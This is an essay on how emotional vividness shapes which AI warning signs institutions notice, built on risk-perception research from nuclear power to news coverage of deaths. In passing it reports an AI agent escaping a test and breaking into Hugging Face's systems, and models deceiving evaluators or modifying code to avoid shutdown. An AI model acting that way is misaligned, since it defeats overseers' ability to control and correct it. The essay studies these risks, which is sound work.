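# How emotional salience affects which AI warning signs institutions notice

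## The claim and how it can be tested

Emotional salience is the degree to which a warning sign draws attention by provoking emotion, apart from how serious it is. In July 2026 an AI agent being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the White House was soon monitoring the incident, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning gradually became harder to read, people would lose a way of overseeing the models, but nobody could photograph the change or give it a date.

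The claim is that companies, regulators and governments react too strongly to AI warning signs that provoke strong emotion and too weakly to those that don't, because emotion affects which warnings get their attention.

### The four premises

A few terms need fixing first. A warning sign is an observation that raises the probability of later serious harm, whether or not it did harm itself. An alignment failure is an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. A slow failure is harm or loss of safety that builds up gradually, with no single event, victim or image to mark it. The claim then runs:

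1. People's sense of danger follows how a hazard feels and how easily examples of it come to mind.
2. Institutions sort warnings through such people.
3. Some serious alignment failures come without an event, a victim or an image.
4. So these failures get less attention than their seriousness warrants, and vivid ones get more.

Findings about people may not apply to institutions, because an institution can write rules that overrule its staff's feelings, much as a hospital can give its emergency nurses a checklist. For AI, those rules are underdeveloped. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes industry safety frameworks with no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, someone has to judge when to respond. Feelings could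 sway that judgment, though the lack of a threshold is not evidence that they do.

The best statement of the case that serious slow failures exist is the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers who study loss of control. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says human oversight is already gradually eroding. She says that models in research settings deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown, and that when similar behavior appears in products, people often dismiss it as "glitches". Her worst case is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices in time. That is a forecast, whereas the laboratory behavior has been observed. A reader who thinks slow failures are mostly mild can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

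A warning shot is an incident of limited harm that shows a larger one is possible, whether or not anyone responds to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a response. The event should be "visceral", sudden and unexpected, and people should blame AI for it. The post calls the slow alternative "frog boiling", in which people get used to each small change. Its best illustration comes from ordinary hacking. In 2021 ransomware hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its own pipeline. Drivers queued for gasoline and the White House stepped in, although the attackers had done no physical damage. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were technically more sophisticated and did real damage, yet they left little impression outside the security community. The comparison suggests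 that vividness matters, but American drivers also lost money and time in the fuel shortage, and nearness alone could explain most of the difference.

### Attention against harm

To call one warning overweighted and another overlooked, one needs a measure of seriousness that owes nothing to attention. Otherwise the argument goes in a circle, with neglect standing as proof of importance. The simplest measure is a ratio:

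weight = share of attention ÷ share of expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A weight of 1 means that a warning gets attention in proportion to its expected harm. A weight above 1 means it gets more attention than that, and a weight below 1 means it gets less.

Here is the sum for a regulator with two warnings on its desk. All the numbers are invented.

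| | Agent escapes from a test | Gradual loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious later harm | 10% | 20% |
| Size of that harm (arbitrary units) | 200 | 400 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 80 |
| Share of expected harm | 20% | 80% |
| Share of staff time | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 3.5 | 0.375 |

On these figures, the escape gets three and a half times as much staff time as its share of expected harm warrants. If a sceptic on the staff puts the chance of harm from the slow trend at 1% instead of 20%, the trend's expected harm drops to 4 and its share of the total to about 17%. The weights become 0.84 for the escape and 1.8 for the trend, so the trend now appears to get too much time and the escape too little, even though the allocation of staff time hasn't changed. Much of the disagreement over neglected AI risks is probably about the probabilities.

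Researchers have used the ratio for decades on causes of death, where the harm is easy to count. Frost, Frank and Maibach (1997), in *Relative risk in the news media*, compared each cause's share of mortality-related text in American print media with its share of deaths. Tobacco received 23% of the text expected from its share of deaths, and illicit drugs received 1,740%. The pattern still appears in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which covers 15 causes of death in 2023. Heart disease and cancer account for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage in three large American outlets. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

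That last figure rests on only 16 deaths, and one quiet year is a poor guide to the expected harm from a hazard that occasionally kills thousands. But even if every year were as bad as 2001, when the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, terrorism's share of the same coverage would still be nearly a hundred times its share of deaths. This imbalance may not be a fault. Our World in Data does not ask newspapers to cover causes of death in proportion to the number of people they kill, since news is about what is new and heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day.

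*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison from newspapers, which are not the institutions in question, to the US government for 2010 to 2019. It ranked ten underlying causes of death, such as tobacco and firearms, by deaths, bills, laws and federal health funding. The rank correlation with deaths was 0.27 for bills, 0.19 for laws and 0.16 for funding, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. With only ten causes, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

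So government attention did not follow deaths, and it did not obviously follow vividness either. Tobacco, with about 440,000 deaths a year, drew the fewest new laws, which fits the claim. But the two causes with the most bills were poor diet and physical inactivity, neither of which is vivid. Firearms got plenty of media coverage but few laws and at most about $900,000 a year for research. Politics seems a likelier explanation for that than a lack of emotional response. An institution can badly misallocate its attention for reasons other than vividness.

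A sensible regulator spends its next hour where it will prevent the most harm, so a smaller danger with an easy fix may deserve more than a proportional share of attention. Proportion is therefore not quite the right ideal, and a weight far from 1 is only a reason to look closer.

For the AI harms that matter most, there is no death count to compare with the attention they receive, so someone has to grade their seriousness on other grounds, preferably before they make headlines. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology propose five severity levels for loss of control, and the difference between levels three and four is whether people can still reverse the situation. Reversibility is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how dull or sensational a problem seems.

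### Hits, errors and hindsight

The ratio measures how much attention a warning gets, not whether the institution was right to act on it. The standard tool for judging that is signal detection theory. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it for scoring intelligence analysts. Each warning falls into one of four categories. The counts below, again invented, are for an institution that receives 200 warnings, ten of them about real dangers.

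| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| The institution acts | Hit: 7 | False alarm: 19 |
| The institution does not act | Missed warning: 3 | Correct dismissal: 171 |

Evidence of danger varies in strength, but an institution must either act or not, so it has to set a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. To catch more real dangers with fewer false alarms, the institution must get better at telling real dangers from unreal ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from a memory test in which one person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a *d′* of about 2, so their memories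 are equally good, but the second person is more willing to say yes.

The claim is that institutions set a lower threshold for vivid AI warnings than for dull ones. If so, vivid warnings should produce more false alarms and dull warnings more misses. Both predictions need checking, because an institution that misses vivid and dull warnings at the same rate is slow in general rather than biased toward vivid ones.

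One vivid failure may also change how much evidence people need before they act on the next warning. McClelland gives the example of the USS *Stark*, an American warship whose crew tracked an Iraqi jet in 1987 without treating it as hostile. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders readier to fire. This is plausible, but he infers it from only two events, and commanders who had just learned that such attacks happen had good reason to become somewhat readier.

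Most writing about ignored warnings fills only one of the four boxes, because it starts from a disaster and works back to the memo that predicted it. A collection made this way from the invented institution above would contain the three warnings that staff wrongly dismissed and leave out the 171 they rightly dismissed, even though fewer than 2% of the 174 dismissals were mistakes.

The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, contained only missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner later gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation and others had labeled false alarms. They concluded that four were false alarms, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions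 on saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but this result depends partly on how they defined a false alarm. They counted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger was absent. This excluded alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer or between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. The exclusion was reasonable for their purpose, but a fair assessment of triage has to include these correct dismissals, and nobody knows how many more there are.

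Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American officials had warnings about several other targets, most often the Panama Canal, according to the History News Network. An investigator could dismiss the Panama warnings as noise only after the attack. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, tested this effect. He gave people a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some also read which outcome had "really" occurred, though for most of them he had made it up. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. In a second experiment, he asked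 people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they could not fully do so.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of this finding, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, so the effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. The missing 171 dismissals are a problem regardless, because their absence results from how authors choose their cases. They would still be missing if every reader had perfect foresight.

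### Rival explanations, and a test that removes them

If an institution overlooked a slow failure it should have caught, vividness is one possible reason, but there are at least four others.

Profit and deadlines are the most familiar alternative explanations for why institutions ignore warning signs. Repairs cost money now, while the harm comes later, perhaps to someone else. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the resistance to precaution to vested interests focused on short-term costs, and an AI company with a launch date has a similar motive. If money is the cause, the company should ignore even vivid warnings when they are expensive to act on, and act on dull ones when the fix is cheap.

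Weak evidence is harder to separate from vividness, because a slow failure has no single event that would make it vivid or easy to prove. A break-in proves that break-ins are possible, whereas a drifting average may be noise. Caution about proof is therefore often sound, although the same chapter criticizes scientists who wait for very strong proof of a causal link.

Responsibility can also be divided. The economist Thomas Schelling lists dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise, in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). A break-in is usually the responsibility of whoever owns the server, but a trend across a whole industry may be nobody's responsibility.

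Finally, the vivid warning may be the more serious or urgent of the two, in which case the institution was right to prioritize it.

The strongest test holds all of this constant and presents similar facts with different vividness. Such tests exist in another field, the assessment of violence risk. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how likely patients were to harm someone after leaving the hospital. Clinicians who read that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent were more inclined to keep the patient in the hospital than those who read that the risk was 20%. The proposed explanation is that people can picture twenty patients but not a percentage. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues tested that idea more directly by varying whether 226 experienced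 clinical psychologists read a vivid or a pallid description of the violent outcome.

The subjects were professionals making the kind of decision they make at work, so these studies are closer to institutional decisions than most laboratory psychology is. But the subjects answered alone and on paper, with no colleague to object and no budget. A version for AI would show safety staff or regulators the same misbehavior by one model as a transcript and as a rate in a table, and ask how many hours each deserves. Outside the laboratory, the closest test is a case where an institution already had the facts in a dull form but acted only after it received them as a story, while costs and responsibilities stayed the same.

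## Dread, novelty and the accident at Three Mile Island

The claim's first premise is partly about how feelings affect people's sense of danger. Research on this grew out of the dispute over nuclear power, which many people feared although most engineers considered it safe. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, traces the research partly to a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr, who compared the risks of various activities with their benefits and found that people accepted more risk when an activity was voluntary. Psychologists suspected that other characteristics mattered too, and set out to measure them.

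### How the psychometric method works

Their approach, the psychometric method, has five steps:

1. Researchers draw up a list of hazards, such as bicycles, surgery and nuclear power.
2. People judge how risky each one is. In the early studies they gave 10 to the least risky item and scaled the rest from there, so that 20 meant twice as risky.
3. People also rate each hazard on several characteristics, such as how new it is or how much they dread it.
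4. The researchers average the ratings, which leaves one number per characteristic for each hazard.
5. They work out which characteristics rise and fall together across the hazards. Factor analysis then replaces each such group with a single score.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues did this in 1978 with 30 hazards and nine characteristics. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans. These are some of their averages, on scales from 1 to 7 except for the last row:

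| | Nuclear power | Handguns | Food coloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.28 | 4.36 | 2.06 |
| Kills many people at once | 5.97 | 4.04 | 2.56 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.71 | 5.53 | 2.60 |
| Harm is delayed | 4.39 | 1.80 | 5.65 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 1.78 | 5.04 |
| Perceived risk (10 = lowest possible) | 64 | 77 | 17 |

Across all 30 hazards, ratings of dread correlated with ratings of fatality (0.75) and of killing many people at once (0.68). Hazards that the exposed people knew less about also tended to be rated as having more delayed effects (0.77) and as less known to science (0.85). But dread had almost no correlation with what the exposed people knew (−0.19). The ratings therefore fall into two groups, and two factors account for 84% of the variation in them.

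The best-known version of this research is Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which compared 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. A hazard scores high on the first factor, dread risk, when people see it as uncontrollable, dreaded, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how it distributes risks and benefits. It scores high on the second, unknown risk, when they see it as unobservable, new, poorly understood and delayed in its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread risk was the better predictor of people's reactions. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

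Different groups can still disagree about the same hazard. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how four groups ranked 30 hazards. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and community-service club ranked it eighth, and experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgments closely followed each hazard's annual death toll, while the other groups' followed it only moderately.

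Sjöberg points out that these few experts couldn't have had special knowledge of 30 very different hazards, so the contrast may not be between emotional laypeople and objective experts. He also describes studies of people judging hazards in their own field, in which nuclear specialists rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did but agreed with the public about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he concludes that experts see risk much as the public does, except that they rate the hazards they are responsible for as drastically smaller. If this is also true of AI companies, their staff may underrate vivid and dull failures alike, which would be a different bias from the one in the claim.

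### What averaging hides

Sjöberg objects mainly to the fourth step, the averaging. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996), he attributes the method's apparent success to a "statistical illusion". In the early studies, the characteristics seemed to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk, but by his account they explain only about 20% when researchers analyze individual answers instead of averages.

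A simple model shows how both figures can come from the same data. Suppose the characteristics explain a fifth of the variation in individual ratings, and the other four fifths are differences between people that have nothing to do with one another. Averaging over *n* people leaves the explained part alone and divides the rest by *n*:

share explained = 1 ÷ (1 + 4/*n*)

The share is 20% for one person and 95% for the average of 75 people, although no individual has become easier to predict.

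Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates these relationships. They add that most studies of individual answers also changed the question, from why some hazards seem riskier than others to why some people worry more than others. This change may partly explain the low figures. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the usual factors explained individuals' answers better than researchers had thought.

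The right figure for an institution depends on who is judging. A government under pressure from public opinion is responding to an average, so the high figure is relevant. In the model above, the figure would be 56% for a safety team of five that pooled independent judgments. It would be 20% for a single engineer deciding which alert to open first, so dread would poorly predict what any one engineer does.

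Sjöberg also suspects that dread is a result of perceived risk and not its cause. People may dread nuclear accidents because they have already concluded that such accidents are dangerous. If so, institutions that focus on dreaded risks are partly responding to a judgment that those risks are serious, as they should. Correlations can't show which causes the other. The experiments on clinicians are better evidence because the researchers changed only how they described the risk.

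More recent studies support the dread factor better than the unknown factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophe, dread and fatality went together for all four, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of them. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks. One dimension, made up largely of dread, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it only partly matched the old unknown factor.

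The link between fear and demands for action looks weaker than it did in the 1970s. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked the hazards by riskiness in nearly the same order as in 1978 (rank correlation 0.83), but no longer wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated highest. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average they considered that level of risk acceptable or nearly so. The finding is tentative because the study had 75 participants, but it is a reason not to treat alarm as a demand for regulation.

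### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Nobody died, and Slovic expected few if any later cancers.

He nevertheless considered it the most costly accident to society in American history. It devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulators tightened their rules, which made reactors more expensive to build and run, and public opposition grew. Reactors around the world operated less, and utilities turned to more expensive sources of energy.

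Slovic explains this by signal potential, the degree to which people take an accident as a sign that worse ones may follow. A train wreck can kill many people without changing what people think about trains, because they believe they understand them. A small reactor accident suggests that the engineers may have misunderstood something. Signal potential is highest for hazards that score high on both factors, so unfamiliarity can matter a great deal after an accident even if it does little to perceived risk beforehand. Slovic and others later studied how media and institutions spread such effects, a process called the social amplification of risk.

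A harmless accident can justify a large change of mind. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a reactor core melts once in 20,000 years of operation, and gives a 10% chance to a rate of once in 1,000 years. These numbers are only for illustration. Then a core melts within the industry's first 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time is 2.47% at the lower rate and 39.3% at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the higher rate is correct becomes:

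(0.10 × 0.393) ÷ (0.10 × 0.393 + 0.90 × 0.0247) ≈ 0.64

The regulator's estimate has risen from 10% to 64%, and the calculation doesn't use the number of deaths. Counting deaths is therefore the wrong way to judge whether people overreacted to Three Mile Island, or to an AI agent that escapes from a test without doing damage.

There had also been a duller warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and came through safely, so this was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that this had led to no new instructions by the time of the accident, 13 months later.

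This fits the claim well. The near miss had already exposed the operators' error, but the reaction came only after a core melted. The case has the usual weakness of hindsight, though, because investigators already knew which accident had happened when they found the memo. Confusion inside the company over who should act could also explain the delay.

### The cost of the reaction

Even if people were right to change their minds, their response may have caused more harm than it prevented. Air pollution from coal plants kills people even in normal operation, so the reaction to Three Mile Island probably cost lives wherever coal replaced a reactor that the accident closed or delayed. The number of deaths depends on how many reactors the United States would otherwise have built, how much of the missing power came from coal, and how many people each unit of coal power kills. The number of reactors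 is especially uncertain, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had nearly ended new orders before the accident.

An article from FEE, an American free-market foundation, links 1,280 cold-related deaths over four years to higher energy prices after Japan stopped using nuclear power in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident. FEE campaigns against what it sees as excessive caution, and its figure concerns unaffordable heating in Japan, so it provides little evidence about coal smoke in America.

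The best-known estimate of the harm from such a reaction comes from research on terrorism. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, examined whether Americans who avoided flying after September 11 died on the roads instead. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. Over the last three months of the year, driving on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips, was up 5.2%. Fatal crashes then stayed above their five-year average for twelve months. Gigerenzer counted 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, or 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per crash, compared with 256 passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

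*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier version of the study, calls this an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. New security checks had also made flying less convenient, and stress may have made people drive worse. Gigerenzer himself calls the number an estimate and says he can't rule out every alternative explanation. Fear plausibly moved some people from planes to cars, but 1,595 is probably too precise.

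Fear did not have this result everywhere. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards traveled less by train for two months, but they didn't drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found that people traveled less on the London Underground after the 2005 bombings, and linked the change to accidents among cyclists. The harm depended on what people did instead. Likewise, if a safety team puts other work aside to investigate a vivid incident, the harm depends on what that work was.

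Slovic argues, against people who call the public irrational, that lay judgments contain legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the risk is shared fairly and whether a single accident could be a catastrophe. This is a good argument about values, since a society may reasonably pay more to prevent one disaster that kills 1,000 people than to prevent 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, because a disaster can destroy a whole community.

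A concern for fairness doesn't excuse mistaken beliefs about the facts. *Rating the Risks* asked people how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official study of reactor safety estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year. That figure excludes later deaths from cancer, so the gap was smaller than it looks, and people had some reason to doubt such confident odds.

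### Where AI falls on the map

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7. Four of them show the pattern:

| | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
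| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had the highest unknown-risk score of the seven hazards but the second-lowest rating for overall risk. Workers who dreaded it more also rated it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while unknown risk had almost no relation to overall risk (−0.05). These correlations come from individual answers, so averaging hasn't inflated them. Dread accounts for about 22% of the variation in overall risk ratings, close to Sjöberg's 20%.

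The survey defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example, so the workers were rating a product that many of them probably used. They answered in April 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would rate an AI system that escaped human control.

The workers also thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than other people of their age and expertise. On a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2, the average was −1.12 for those in information technology and −0.56 for the others. The technology workers reported safer habits, but they were comparing themselves with people of equal expertise, so at least some of them were probably overconfident. People with similar training handle many of the warnings inside AI companies.

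Slow alignment failures are a problem for the claim. They are hard to observe, delayed and poorly understood, so they should score high on unknown risk. If people feared the unknown, as early accounts of this research suggested, these failures should alarm them.

The evidence mostly suggests that unfamiliar risks worry people less. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, higher unknown risk went with lower perceived risk, and higher dread went with higher perceived risk to about the same degree. People considered the harms of food coloring delayed and poorly known, for example, but hardly worried about them. Unfamiliarity seems to matter most after an accident, when it makes people expect worse ones. That leaves a narrower version of the claim, that slow failures lose attention because they evoke little dread and involve no accident for people to interpret.

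Some slow hazards do evoke dread. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people saw the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, did not find the usual two factors. For climate change, the questions about how well people knew the risk fell into the same group as those about threat, dread and morality. Climate change is gradual, but people have heard where it may lead. How much dread a slow failure evokes may depend largely on whether its description includes the outcome. A survey that described AI oversight eroding until humans permanently lost control might also get high dread scores. One that described the same trend as a small yearly fall in how much of a model's reasoning people can read probably would not.

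Researchers choose the hazards in all of these surveys, and this limit matters more for triage than the number of factors does. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) had participants rate their concern about twelve named AI risks and then about ten concrete scenarios, because people judge concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also build on the psychometric approach, in which people rate items that researchers give them. Hussain and colleagues improved their predictions by adding data on free associations, the words that come to mind when someone reads a cue word, but a researcher had supplied the cue there too.

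Ratings show how people react to a hazard once someone has pointed it out, so they can't show which warnings nobody would point out or remember when setting priorities. A regulator might rate "gradual loss of oversight" 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire and never raise it in a meeting. A better survey would first ask safety staff to write down, without seeing a list, the AI risks they plan to work on next month, and then ask them to rate a full set. Risks that got high ratings but were missing from the unprompted answers would be the ones people take seriously when asked about them but otherwise overlook.

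## How feeling and recall shape judgments of risk

According to the availability heuristic, people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. According to the affect heuristic, they judge a thing's risks and benefits by their quick overall feeling that it is good or bad, which psychologists call affect.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the first theory in *Availability*, that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

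In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. When a separate group tried to recall the names, the average person remembered 12.3 of the very famous people but only 8.4 of the others.

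Anyone who judged from those remembered names would think that famous people made up 59% of the list, when the true figure was 49%. Now suppose a regulator has received 20 vivid warnings and 80 dull ones, and remembers them at the same two rates, 65% and 42%. The vivid share of what the regulator remembers is:

(20 × 0.65) ÷ (20 × 0.65 + 80 × 0.42) ≈ 0.28

The bias raises vivid warnings' share of the regulator's memories from 20% to 28%, a modest increase that still matters. For that share to reach 70%, each vivid warning would have to be about nine times as memorable as a dull one.

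A better-known experiment asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. 105 of them chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people made this mistake because it is easier to search memory by first letter. But only eight consonants are more common in third place, and the experiment used five of them, so people who had correctly learned that most consonants are more common at the start of words would have made the same mistake. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and found little support for availability, though the result with famous names has held up better.

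### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, extended the theory from word lists to real dangers. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

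In another experiment, people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the toll from 40 other causes. These are some of the average estimates (geometric means) of 39 participants:

| | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
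| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

When people estimated how often various causes of death occur, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, whether dramatic or not. They also gave dramatic causes higher estimates than quiet causes of similar frequency. The average guess for homicide was less than half the true number, although homicide is a famous example of an overestimated risk. The guess was high only compared with guesses for equally common causes. An institution could likewise give vivid AI failures more attention than dull ones, but still give both too little.

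Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to one group that publicity and memorable details distort such judgments, showed them earlier participants' wrong answers, and asked them to do better. This group improved 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for a group that received no explanation.

News coverage may distort people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about diseases. The number of deaths reported for each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates.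 With actual death rates held constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. *Facts vs. Fears* notes that the influence could also run the other way, with editors printing what readers already consider important.

The figures from Our World in Data showed that the bias in coverage persists. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes Calvin Isch's study of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. The study also found that articles about chronic disease mostly discussed what individuals could change, while those about sensational risks focused more on public policy. This difference in content may matter more to governments than the volume of coverage, because it affects which dangers look like a government's job.

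The bias in people's estimates has not replicated as well as the bias in news coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the 1978 data together with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. News coverage favored dramatic causes of death in all three studies, but people's estimates did so only in the original. The combined data were five to seven times more likely if drama had no effect on the estimates than if it had one. Pachur compared rankings, which can hide smaller distortions. He counted breast and lung cancer as dramatic, following remarks in the original papers, but the result was the same when he used 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was.

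The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. So people do seem to judge by remembered examples, but they may discount the ones they know only from the news. If AI safety staff do the same, a failure that a colleague had to clean up will influence them more than a widely reported one at another company. Gradual trends would still influence them less, since few people can remember encountering one. Pachur's result concerns estimates of frequency, so news coverage may still affect how worried people feel.

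### Ease of recall or number of examples

Famous names are easier to recall, but people also recall more of them, so the early experiments couldn't show whether the feeling of ease affects people's judgments or only the number of examples does. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the two in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe either 6 occasions on which they had been assertive, or unassertive, which was easy, or 12, which was hard. The students then rated their own assertiveness.

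Students who described 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than students who described 6 (5.2 versus 6.3 out of 10). For unassertive occasions the pattern reversed, with ratings of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. The students apparently took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't that sort of person. The result was statistically marginal (*p* < 0.071), but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern more clearly. In a third, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) summarize, participants could blame their difficulty on distracting music, and they felt more assertive after describing 12 examples than after 6.

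Weingarten and Hutchinson's (2017) meta-analysis of the many later studies that used this method found a medium-sized effect on average. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of that effect, and there were signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), only the assertiveness study failed to replicate when researchers repeated 12 experiments with a large national sample.

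If the effect is real, a manager who wants a team to notice slow failures, such as gradually weakening oversight, would be safer asking for three examples than a dozen. The last few of a dozen may be so hard to find that the team concludes the problem is rare.

### One feeling for both risk and benefit

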